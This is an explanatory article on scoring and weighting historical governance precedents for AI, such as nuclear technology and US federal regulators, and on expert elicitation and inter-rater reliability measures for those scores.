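# Weighting, aggregation and sensitivity analysis when comparing governance precedents for AI

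## What a table of precedents compares

A governance precedent for artificial intelligence (AI) is an earlier technology, treaty or regulator that someone proposes as a model for governing AI. Nuclear technology is the most familiar example, and others include the internet, genetic engineering, and the agencies that supervise banks and aircraft. The choice matters because each precedent comes with its own institutions. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, lists calls for an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, for the kind of openness that shaped the internet, and for a moratorium like the one biologists observed on some DNA experiments in the 1970s.

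One way to choose between precedents is to score each one on the same features, decide how much each feature counts, and combine the scores. This procedure comes from multi-criteria analysis, a set of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. Governments use it for decisions such as where to build a road or store nuclear waste.

### Why score precedents instead of arguing for one

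Most writing on governance precedents for AI argues for or against a single precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Critics of such work point to differences: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

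Arguments of this kind are hard to settle because two people can agree on most of the facts and still reach opposite verdicts. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison on three grounds: AI's wide scope, its lack of inputs that one party can withhold from others, and its gradual effect on the balance of power. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts the comparison only for consequences. On this account, AI resembles nuclear technology in its irreversible and possibly catastrophic harms and in being dual-use, with both peaceful and military or malicious applications, but it has far lower barriers to entry, since fission needs rare materials while a released AI model costs little to distribute. Both works therefore treat access to AI as a difference from nuclear technology. They disagree about how much that difference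 should count against the similarity in possible harms, and neither gives it a numerical weight.

Scoring makes that figure explicit. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, lists the advantages over informal judgement. Anyone can see and challenge the choice of criteria, experts can do the scoring separately from the decision-makers, and the scores and weights leave an audit trail. The manual also cites psychological research showing that people lean towards whatever resembles something familiar and give too much influence to recent or memorable cases. This is a particular hazard with precedents, because few things are as memorable as Hiroshima. Vermeer doubts that public fear of AI will ever match the fear left by the bombings and the Chernobyl accident.

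Another reason to compare several precedents is that, as *analysis of key ai analogies* argues, relying on one analogy produces blind spots and overconfidence. This post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares AI with seven things, from electricity to climate change, and concludes that nothing matches it closely across more than 50 dimensions relevant to governance. The choice of analogy can also affect law, and the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* traces the influence of metaphors from a technology's development through to legislation and court decisions.

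Somebody still has to use judgement to pick the features and decide how much each matters, and the Department for Communities and Local Government concedes that there is subjectivity throughout the exercise. But a critic can now point to the number they dispute.

### Scores, weights and sums

Each row of the table is a precedent, each column is a dimension (a feature on which every precedent is scored), and each cell holds a score. The manuals call this table a performance matrix. Many comparisons present only the table and leave readers to form their own view.

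To get a single figure for each precedent, the analyst gives every dimension a weight, which is its share of the total. The weights sum to 1. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the products gives a weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a more recent UK government guide, treats this as the standard form. With scores *v* and weights *w*, the overall value *V* is:

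*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + …

Suppose someone wants a model for an AI regulator and cares about two things, expert staff and willingness to punish large companies. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Precedent | Expertise | Enforcement | Weighted sum (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | Weighted sum (weights 0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
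| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

With equal weights, regulator A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 and regulator B scores 0.60, so B leads. Changing only the weights, to 0.7 for expertise and 0.3 for enforcement, raises A's score to 0.69 and puts it ahead.

A can win despite its weak enforcement because a weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. The analyst may want this compensation, but it can also produce odd results. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) compares US federal agencies, and the National Science Foundation ranks in the top few per cent overall, even though it funds research and does not regulate. More than 37% of its staff hold doctorates, and its high score on that measure outweighed low scores on the three other dimensions for which the researchers had data.

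Precedent C scores below A and B on both dimensions, so no choice of weights can put it first. A and B therefore dominate C. One precedent dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and strictly better on at least one. Dominance is useful because it settles a comparison before anyone has to argue about weights. The Department for Communities and Local Government says it is rare in practice, and suggests asking whether a dominated option has some merit that the table omits. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a table that leaves out cost, where striking out a dominated option is premature because that option may be cheaper.

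Readers often add up a table that nobody has weighted, for example by counting the favourable cells in each row. In its manual, the Department for Communities and Local Government calls this a common misuse. Counting cells amounts to choosing equal weights for every dimension without defending that choice. The Department also advises against using scores from 0 to 100 in a table that will never be weighted, because readers would be tempted to add them up.

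### Four technologies and four features

The best-known small table of AI precedents comes from Vermeer, who chose four technologies because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance and because the technologies differ in important ways. The table below is transposed so that each precedent has a row.

| Precedent | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to compete in development | Controllable physical assets |
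|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Several cells depend on what one counts as part of a precedent. The "No" for dual use under genetic engineering describes policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research. Vermeer deliberately treats biological weapons separately, and adds in a footnote that later changes in biotechnology complicate the lessons. Encryption gets a "No" for controllable assets even though it runs on hardware, because the assets that mattered were algorithms and software, and US export controls failed to contain them. The internet is also largely intangible, but it gets a "Yes", and governments did exert some control through the equipment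 that carries it.

The four columns are also a selection, as Vermeer says, and the accompanying text relies on features that the table omits. One is who led development, which was the state for nuclear technology and encryption but has so far been private companies for AI. Another is agreement about the dangers. Researchers in genetic engineering broadly agreed that the risks were real even when they disagreed about the remedy, and Vermeer finds no such consensus on AI. A fifth or sixth column could well change which precedent looks closest to AI.

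A "Yes" in the table records that a technology has a feature. Whether that feature makes the technology a good model for AI depends on whether AI has it too. Nuclear technology is therefore not necessarily the best model, even though it has four "Yes" cells, no other row has more than two, and it formally dominates the other three.

The table deliberately has no row for AI, because Vermeer holds that the choice of precedent depends on how AI develops, and sketches three possibilities. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that someone can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks turn out to be minimal, the internet is the better guide, with the private sector setting standards by consensus. The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to build. For this, Vermeer points to genetic engineering, where trusted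 scientific bodies helped researchers agree on norms, and warns against repeating the attempt to restrict encryption. Even with the scope narrowed to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), Vermeer allows that different kinds of AI might fit different scenarios at the same time.

### Federal agencies and six features

For their agency study, Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out to search systematically across every US federal agency for which they could find data. They had noticed that researchers mostly picked case studies for AI regulation by intuition. They limited the search to the United States partly for practical reasons and partly because most of the leading AI companies are there.

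The researchers used earlier case studies, some of them their own, to choose six features that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. They call these features variables, which are dimensions in the terms used above. They based three of the measures on existing data and built the other three by counting key terms in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US federal rules.

| Dimension | What it should capture | Measure |
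|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How heavily the agency restricts those it regulates | Number of binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in its rules |
| Expertise | How far it draws on expert knowledge | Share of employees with a doctorate |
| Enforcement | Action against powerful companies | Size and number of fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 share index |
| Risk assessment | Whether staff or companies must assess risks | Count of 23 main terms and their variants |
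| Uncertainty | Whether the rules require analysis of uncertain matters | Count of 24 main terms and their variants |
| Tail risk | Attention to unlikely but disastrous events | Count of 20 main terms and their variants (discarded) |

Each measure is a proxy for the quality the researchers wanted to compare, and some proxies are better than others. The share of doctorates does not count outside advisers. Fines miss agencies that punish in other ways, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. A higher intensity score is not always better. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite some evidence that more heavily regulated facilities do more to prevent pollution, but they also say that a regulator can restrict too much.

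The figures for tail risk were dropped because expert raters agreed no better than chance on which terms belonged on the list. This removed only one column in six, but the loss matters more than that suggests, because catastrophic, low-probability harm is a large part of why people make the nuclear comparison. The finished table does not show which regulators handle such harm well.

As a check, the researchers asked five people who knew many agencies well, including academic specialists and former officials, which agencies came to mind for each quality. The answers fitted some measures better than others. Interviewees named the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for all six qualities, and it scored in the top 5% on all five surviving measures. Three interviewees praised the Department of Transportation's enforcement, but it reached only the 36th percentile, above about a third of the agencies.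 Two thought that the FDA dealt well with uncertainty, but its rules contained none of the key terms. Two said that no agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risk. The researchers acknowledge that five interviews cannot validate a data set, but the mismatches show which columns to trust least.

This may not matter much for Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who wanted a long list of cases for others to study in depth. They say the results are neither endorsements of any agency's approach nor definitive rankings. A few strange entries, such as the rules on hemp production and locomotive horns, are acceptable in a long list as long as it does not miss many good ones. Someone who treats the top agency as the answer to how the United States should regulate AI is drawing a stronger conclusion from the data than Anderson-Samways and colleagues did.

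### Three questions that look alike

People can ask which precedent resembles AI, which one has the traits they want in an AI regulator, or which one is strongest on a single quality. The RAND table answers one of these questions, and the agency study answers the other two.

Vermeer examines how closely precedents resemble AI, and AI Frontiers, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* and *analysis of key ai analogies* argue about the same question. It is the only one of the three questions that needs an AI profile, meaning AI's own values on the same dimensions, because closeness is measured against that profile. A higher value on a dimension does not necessarily make a precedent a closer match. High barriers to entry, for example, make nuclear technology a good match for AI if only a few companies can afford to build it, and a poor match if anyone can.

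The combined table in the agency study compares agencies on desirable traits. The researchers consider AI only when choosing which dimensions to include, and after that a higher score counts in an agency's favour. The methods in the two UK manuals are also designed to compare desirability, since they assume that the top of each scale is the most preferred level. The same arithmetic can measure resemblance to AI only if closeness to AI replaces the raw score.

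A reader interested in a single quality needs only one column of the table, without weights, a sum or an AI profile. Anderson-Samways and colleagues rank the precedents on each surviving dimension, and the leaders vary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ranks first on enforcement, and the EPA ranks first on uncertainty. The Federal Reserve ranks first on risk assessment, with 1,165 uses of the key terms against 409 for the EPA. Someone designing the fines in an AI law has good reason to start with the SEC, regardless of its overall score or how little stock exchanges resemble language models.

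The precedent most similar to AI may not be the best model for governing it. Nuclear technology may be the closest match for some future AI, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power plants, is only at the 48th percentile for enforcement against large companies. A clearer example is Vermeer's case of dangerous AI that anyone can build on ordinary computers. Such AI most resembles encryption on the four features in the table, but Vermeer advises against copying encryption's governance.

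A precedent that matches AI poorly can still be useful. Many of the works Hatz reviewed use nuclear history as a source of concepts such as deterrence, ambitious ideas that would otherwise sound naive, and warnings, none of which depends on close similarity. The Baruch Plan, a 1940s US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed after the Soviet Union took it for an attempt to lock in American dominance. A government drafting an AI treaty while its own companies are ahead can learn from that, whether or not chips resemble uranium.

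## Getting scores from experts

The scores in a table of precedents can come from judgement, as in Vermeer's RAND table, or from counting a proxy for the quality of interest, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues did for federal agencies. Most precedents need judgement, because nobody keeps statistics on how far a technology depends on things a government can control. But one person's judgement is hard to check. For example, Vermeer gives nuclear technology and the internet the same "Yes" for controllable physical assets. A reader who would have given the internet a "No" cannot tell whether they disagree with Vermeer about the history of the internet or about what the column means.

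Ecologists, doctors planning trials for rare diseases and others who rely on expert opinion have developed routines for this problem, called structured expert elicitation. Historians have mostly ignored them. In *Past Answers to Present Concerns*, Haldon, Mordechai and colleagues (2024) find this surprising and propose that large groups of historians, archaeologists and other specialists anonymously score their confidence in claims about the past, then deliberate. The results would show where specialists agree and where they disagree. Haldon and colleagues also say that policymakers tend to pick historical examples that fit what they already think, and people choosing governance precedents tend to do the same.

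### Writing the scale

The first step is to define the dimension. "Controllable physical assets" could refer to assets that governments did control or to assets they could have controlled. Raters who read it differently will give different scores even if they agree on every fact.

Each point on the scale then needs a description. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report that critics find constructed scales vague and say they lead to inconsistent or value-laden answers. The paper's example is the Great Barrier Reef, where experts mostly grade conditions from "Very Good" to "Very Poor". Hemming and colleagues prefer to ask for real quantities, which works for some dimensions of a precedent, such as the number of companies that can supply a key material. For the other dimensions, the descriptions should refer to facts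 that a rater could look up.

The scale below is an invented example. Its dimension is how far governments could limit who develops a technology by controlling physical things needed to develop it.

| Score | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Development requires only knowledge, software and equipment that people already own for other purposes. |
| 1 | Specialised equipment or material helps, but developers can manage without it or make their own. |
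| 2 | Development requires specialised equipment or material, but many suppliers in many countries sell it and authorities cannot track most of it. |
| 3 | Development requires equipment or material from a few suppliers. Authorities can track most of it, but a determined buyer can hide some or find a substitute. |
| 4 | Development requires scarce material or large facilities that have no substitute and that inspectors can find and count. |

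Encryption software would probably get a 0. Nuclear weapons would get a 3 or a 4, depending on how easily a state can hide an enrichment plant. The internet and genetic engineering, which the RAND table marks "Yes" along with nuclear technology, could well get different scores. The numbers only rank the descriptions, so the step from 0 to 1 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Raters also need a date and a stage of development. Training a leading AI model takes large stocks of specialised chips, while copying a released model takes almost nothing, so AI might get a 3 at one stage and a 0 at the other. If a row is labelled only "AI", each rater may choose a stage without saying so. A label such as "Training of the most capable AI models, end of 2026" specifies both the stage and the date.

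Trying the scale on a few outsiders first is worthwhile, although it will not catch every problem. The agencies that collected the reef data reviewed Hemming and colleagues' 14 questions for clarity, but two still turned out to be ambiguous.

### Choosing the raters

Reputation is a poor guide to who will score well. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, cite research in which publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy. They still want people who know the subject, but they emphasise variety and suggest 10 to 20 experts. They also advise recording why people decline, because people keen to take part may hold stronger opinions than others. Recommendations can also narrow a panel. Participants named 85 men and 37 women when Hemming and colleagues asked them for experts on the reef.

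A panel that scores precedents most needs members with different attitudes to comparing those precedents with AI. Arms-control specialists know the nuclear treaties best, but many have spent their careers assuming that such treaties work. The panel should also include people who study internet standards, biosecurity or bank supervision, and some who think that comparing AI with any of these is a mistake.

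### Scoring twice

Each expert first scores alone and writes down a reason for every score. Working alone keeps experts from adjusting their scores toward that of the first or most senior speaker. With the written reasons, reviewers can later tell whether two experts who gave a 1 and a 4 were looking at different evidence or reading the scale differently.

The best-known way to continue is the Delphi method. A coordinator sends the experts an anonymous summary of the group's answers and asks them to answer again, often for several rounds and usually aiming for agreement. Anonymity protects a junior researcher who contradicts a famous one. But experts who see little more than a summary may never discover that they misread the question, and aiming for agreement can hide a real dispute.

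The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds a facilitated discussion. Experts give private estimates, see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss the differences, and then make a second private estimate. The coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues instead of estimating quantities, which is closer to what a table of precedents needs. It kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort individual judgements. Jiang and colleagues point out that a facilitator still has to stop confident people from taking over the discussion.

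Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 76 people who predicted future measurements on the reef. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would find per two-minute tow, and the answer was 0.14. During the discussion, one participant changed an estimate of 60 to 0.6, and another realised that they had put the reef near the wrong town. Across the questions, pooled group estimates almost always beat individual ones.

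*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that people judging whether published findings would hold up when repeated moved towards the correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 67% for individuals in another study. Both studies could check the estimates against an outcome. No later measurement will show the internet's true score on controllable assets, so for precedents the main benefit to expect is fewer misunderstandings.

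Discussion tends to bring scores closer together. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts scored how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as experts' scores converge, fell in the second round for 85% of the vertebrate scores and 88% of the plant scores. This doesn't prove the scores became more accurate, since experts can converge on a mistake.

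The analyst should publish the individual scores from both rounds beside the average in the table, so that readers can see any remaining spread. An average of 2 can come from ten raters who all chose 2, or from five who chose 0 and five who chose 4, none of whom believes the score should be 2. The analyst can later rerun the comparison with the low scores and with the high ones.

### Why scorers should not set the weights

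The experts who score the precedents should not also decide how much each dimension counts. AU4DM's *Decision Support Tools for Complex Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a guide from a network of researchers and officials, distinguishes uncertainty about the outside world, which data and expertise can reduce, from uncertainty about values. It treats the weight of an objective as uncertainty about values, which decision-makers have to settle by thinking through what they want. A nuclear engineer knows better than a minister whether inspectors can find an enrichment plant, but has no special authority on how much that should matter.

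Someone who sets both the scores and the weights can raise a favourite precedent's scores and then the weights on the dimensions where it does well, perhaps without noticing. The group that scores and the group that sets the weights should not see each other's numbers until both have finished.

The division is less clear when the question is which precedent most resembles AI. How much weight controllable materials deserve depends in part on whether they are the reason nuclear treaties worked, which is partly a historical question. Experts can supply written evidence on such points and leave the choice of weights to others.

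### An experiment with rated analogies

The evidence on IDEA comes from estimates of quantities and scores for single cases, and none of it tests whether rating analogies leads to better conclusions. An experiment in Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) comes closer to testing this. They suspected that people who reason from analogy stop at the first case that supports their view. In one of their examples, the EPA approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after looking at a single comparable site, the British port of Milford Haven. That port had not operated long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

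Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. They emailed specialists in conflict and forecasting and asked some of them to pick the most likely outcome. They asked others to describe as many similar conflicts as they could, list each one's similarities and differences, rate its similarity from 0 to 10, and say which of the possible outcomes was most like the way it ended. The researchers then applied a fixed rule and forecast the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy.

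They also tried other ways of getting a forecast from the same material. The percentages below are averages over the eight conflicts.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts without a set method (106 forecasts) | 32% |
| Outcome of the most similar analogy (97 forecasts) | 46% |
| Experts' own forecasts after rating their analogies (94 forecasts) | 42% |
| Outcome that the most analogies shared | 40% |
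| Outcome with the highest total similarity | 39% |
| Analogies split between outcomes by share of similarity ratings | 40% |
| Analogies split between outcomes by average similarity rating | 39% |

The fixed rule did better than the experts' final forecasts partly because experts sometimes ignored their own analogies. In 22 cases they made forecasts that their analogies did not support. They were right in 25% of these, and the rule would have been right in 45%. This is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone sees the scores.

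The four rules that pooled all the analogies did slightly worse than the rule that used only the closest one. If this carried over to AI, a government might learn more from its closest precedent than from an average of several. But a gap of six or seven percentage points over eight conflicts is weak evidence. Thinking of more than one analogy still helped, since experts with two or more made correct forecasts 56% of the time, against 38% for those with only one. The figure was 60% when experts with two or more also had direct experience of their closest analogy, though this is based on only 23 forecasts.

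Experts who collaborated with colleagues were right about as often as those who worked alone (42% of the time versus 44%). This is at most weak evidence against the discussion stage of IDEA, because Green and Armstrong let participants collaborate however they liked and did not collect private estimates before and after.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They considered this unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But fewer people answered the more demanding questionnaire, and Green and Armstrong moved 44 of their forecasts into the unaided group because the experts who made them could think of no analogy. The 46% therefore comes from people who were willing to do more work and could recall a similar conflict, and they might have forecast better anyway. The results also varied a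 good deal between conflicts. In the nurses' dispute the unaided experts did better, by 73% to 57%, and in the takeover both groups did worse than chance.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not fully match the task of designing an AI regulator. A pay dispute ends within months in one of a few ways, so forecasts of it can be checked. The designer of an AI regulator has no list of possible answers and may never find out whether another model would have worked better. The experts also gave each analogy one overall rating, while a table of precedents splits similarity into dimensions. Green and Armstrong leave open whether a more structured rating would improve accuracy, and suggest trying Delphi for it.

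### Counting words in legal texts

Counting terms avoids most of the work of getting scores from experts. Once Anderson-Samways and colleagues had their lists of terms, a computer could search the whole Code of Federal Regulations, which is too long for a panel to read, and anyone who repeats the search should get the same numbers. Two specialists in regulation still judged whether each main term belonged on the list, and a third joined them for risk assessment. The researchers also had to remove false matches, such as "interest rate risk", which their search had picked up through the phrase "rate risk".

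The counts can differ sharply from experts' judgments. Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed five specialists. All five named the EPA as an agency that relies heavily on risk assessment, and only one named the Federal Reserve. Yet the Federal Reserve leads the counts, and nearly half of its terms come from a single rule on how much capital banks must hold. The list of terms includes forms of "risk-weigh", and capital rules assign risk weights to banks' assets, so banking vocabulary probably explains much of the lead. A rule on locomotive horns also contains more of the listed terms (182) than the main rule for licensing nuclear plants (140).

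Three of the interviewees objected that the wording of regulations may not match what agencies do day to day. Experts can take practice into account, but they are more likely to name famous agencies, and five people cannot know hundreds of agencies equally well. Counting is therefore better for drawing up a long list, and expert scoring is better for comparing the few cases that remain.

### Language models as raters

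Language models can read the volume of text that a word count needs, and they can also apply a written description. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared their own coding with that of 13 models on 14 yes-or-no tasks from political science. The humans and models followed the same instructions for 100 texts per task. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with each other, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

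Better instructions made a large difference on one task, deciding whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics. After Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. The humans may have improved partly because they had written the new rules and seen the texts before, but that cannot explain why the models improved. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were too long for them to follow.

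Raters find it harder to agree on a score from 0 to 4 than on a yes or no. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports graded ratings of emotional support from chatbots, including 60 cases that two experts both rated. On a similar agreement scale, the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the quality they were rating, and two language models' agreement with the experts' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. An average is less erratic than either expert's ratings and so is easier to agree with, which means these results do not show that the models beat the experts.

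Agreement with humans may also be the wrong test. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained coders label teachers' messages using a list of 72 codes. The models' labels overlapped with the humans' much less (0.30) than the humans' did with each other (0.52). But a different expert, who compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them, preferred the human answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For some codes, this expert rejected the interpretation that the human coders shared. The result depends on one person's taste, but it is a reason not to treat a panel's consensus as the truth.

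In all three studies, the raters had the relevant text in front of them, but scoring a precedent takes knowledge of what happened and why. Models have learned from a large literature that already compares AI with nuclear weapons, and several may share its slant, so agreement among ten models should not count as ten independent judgments. Models are more useful before the experts start scoring. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find cases for humans to review and instructions to rewrite, and a draft scale for precedents could be tested the same way at little cost. If the models' scores appear in the final table, they belong in a separate column so that they don't affect the panel's result.

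## Checking that raters agree

After a panel has scored the precedents, each cell of the table holds one score from each rater. Averaging these scores makes sense only if another panel with the same instructions would have given roughly the same ones. Otherwise the averages depend more on who sat on the panel than on the precedents. Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters agree beyond chance. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a 1988 review that compared 43 ways to measure it.

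All of these measures need raters who worked separately. In a two-round protocol such as IDEA, that means using the scores from before the discussion. Each dimension also needs its own agreement figure, because poor agreement on one is easy to miss when agreement on five others is good. Artstein, a researcher at the Institute for Creative Technologies, warns that an overall coefficient can mask differences between items and between raters.

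### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. But raters who ignore the items can also agree most of the time. Vach and Gerke (2023) give the arithmetic in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two raters each answer "yes" to 90% of the questions, chosen at random, they will both say "yes" to 81% and both say "no" to 1%, for a total agreement of 82%. Agreement falls to 58% if they each say "yes" 70% of the time, and to 50% if they say it half the time. Agreement of 80% is therefore respectable for raters who say "yes" half the time, but worse than chance for those who say it 90% of the time.

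Raw agreement also falls as the number of possible answers rises. A column scored from 0 to 4 will usually look less reliable than a yes-or-no column, even if the raters took equal care over both.

Most coefficients correct for this with the same formula, where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the agreement expected by chance, *A*ₑ, depends on a model of how raters behave, and that different coefficients use different models.

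### Which coefficient for which scores

Cohen's kappa is the usual choice for two raters and yes-or-no answers. Its chance agreement, *A*ₑ, is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own rate of "yes" answers but ignored the items. With rates *p* and *q*, *A*ₑ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose two raters judge whether each of 20 technologies was dual-use. Both say "yes" to nine and "no" to seven, only the first says "yes" to three, and only the second says "yes" to one. They agree on 16 of 20, or 0.80. The first rater said "yes" 60% of the time and the second 50%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

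On an ordered scale, ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) sets out for a related coefficient, the credit for scores *k* and *l* is:

*w* = 1 − ((*k* − *l*) / (highest score − lowest score))²

On a scale from 0 to 4, squared weights give two scores 0.94 of full credit if they are one step apart, 0.75 if they are two apart, 0.44 if three and none if four. Linear weights, which leave out the squaring, give 0.75 for one step and 0.50 for two. The analyst then applies the same formula as before to the credited agreement.

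The choice can matter a good deal. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scored 89 AI models on several dimensions, a task much like scoring precedents, after two raters had tried the scheme on a sample of 20. Their scores differed most on the access and deployment dimension, but always by one level, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912. That is reassuring if a one-level difference is unimportant. But on the scale for controllable physical assets in the previous section, the step from 2 to 3 separates technologies with many suppliers from those with a few, and a treaty could depend on that distinction. Quadratic weights would hardly penalise a panel for disagreeing about it.

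Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Its formula is:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from all the raters' scores. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if two scores match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. For ordered scores, it depends on how many of the panel's ratings lie between the two. This last measure suits scales made of written descriptions because it does not require the steps to be equal.

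Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. This is useful for precedents because an arms-control specialist may reasonably decline to score bank supervision. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example with four raters, 12 items and seven of the 48 ratings missing. The calculation uses every item with at least two ratings, since a single rating has nothing to be compared with. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers.

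The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as marks from 0 to 100 or estimates of how many companies could supply a material. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the precedents:

ICC = *V*(precedents) / (*V*(precedents) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error))

Here *V*(raters) is the variance that arises because some raters score consistently higher than others, and *V*(error) is the remaining variance. Suppose one rater gives three precedents 20, 50 and 80, and another gives them 40, 70 and 100. They agree on the order and the gaps, but the second is always 20 points higher. The version above, which measures absolute agreement, gives 0.82. A version that measures only consistency leaves out *V*(raters) and gives 1. Absolute agreement is the safer choice if different raters score different precedents, because a generous rater would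 then raise the scores of only some precedents.

A report should also state whether the figure refers to one rater or to the average of the panel. If the single-rater figure is 0.40, the figure for the average of ten raters is about 0.87. The larger number means that another ten raters would probably produce similar averages, not that the ten agreed with each other. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of reasoning from court judgments, gives the full label a reader needs to interpret the number: two-way random-effects, absolute-agreement, single-measures.

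Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa for yes-or-no answers and other categories, and works with two or more raters. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no answers, the estimate is *A*ₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate of "yes" answers. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered and numerical scores.

| Scores | Usual coefficient | If ratings are missing |
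|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Leave out items that either rater skipped, or use alpha |
| Yes or no, more than two raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha uses every item with two or more ratings |
| Ordered, such as 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa for two raters, ordinal alpha for more | Ordinal alpha |
| Numerical | Intraclass correlation | Interval alpha |
| Categories, with nearly all answers the same | AC1 alongside kappa or alpha | Alpha, with the raw counts |

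These coefficients are of little use when the table has few rows. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. A comparison of AI precedents may have only four rows, as Vermeer's does, and the interval would be so wide that the analyst might as well print every rater's scores. A panel that wants a meaningful figure can first test its scale on 30 or 40 past technologies and regulators, including many that nobody would propose as a model for AI.

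### When nearly every answer is "yes"

Suppose two raters judge 20 items. They both say "yes" to 18, and each says "no" to one item that the other accepted. They agree on 90% of the items, and each says "yes" 95% of the time.

| Coefficient | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 | (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095 = −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 | (0.900 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89 |

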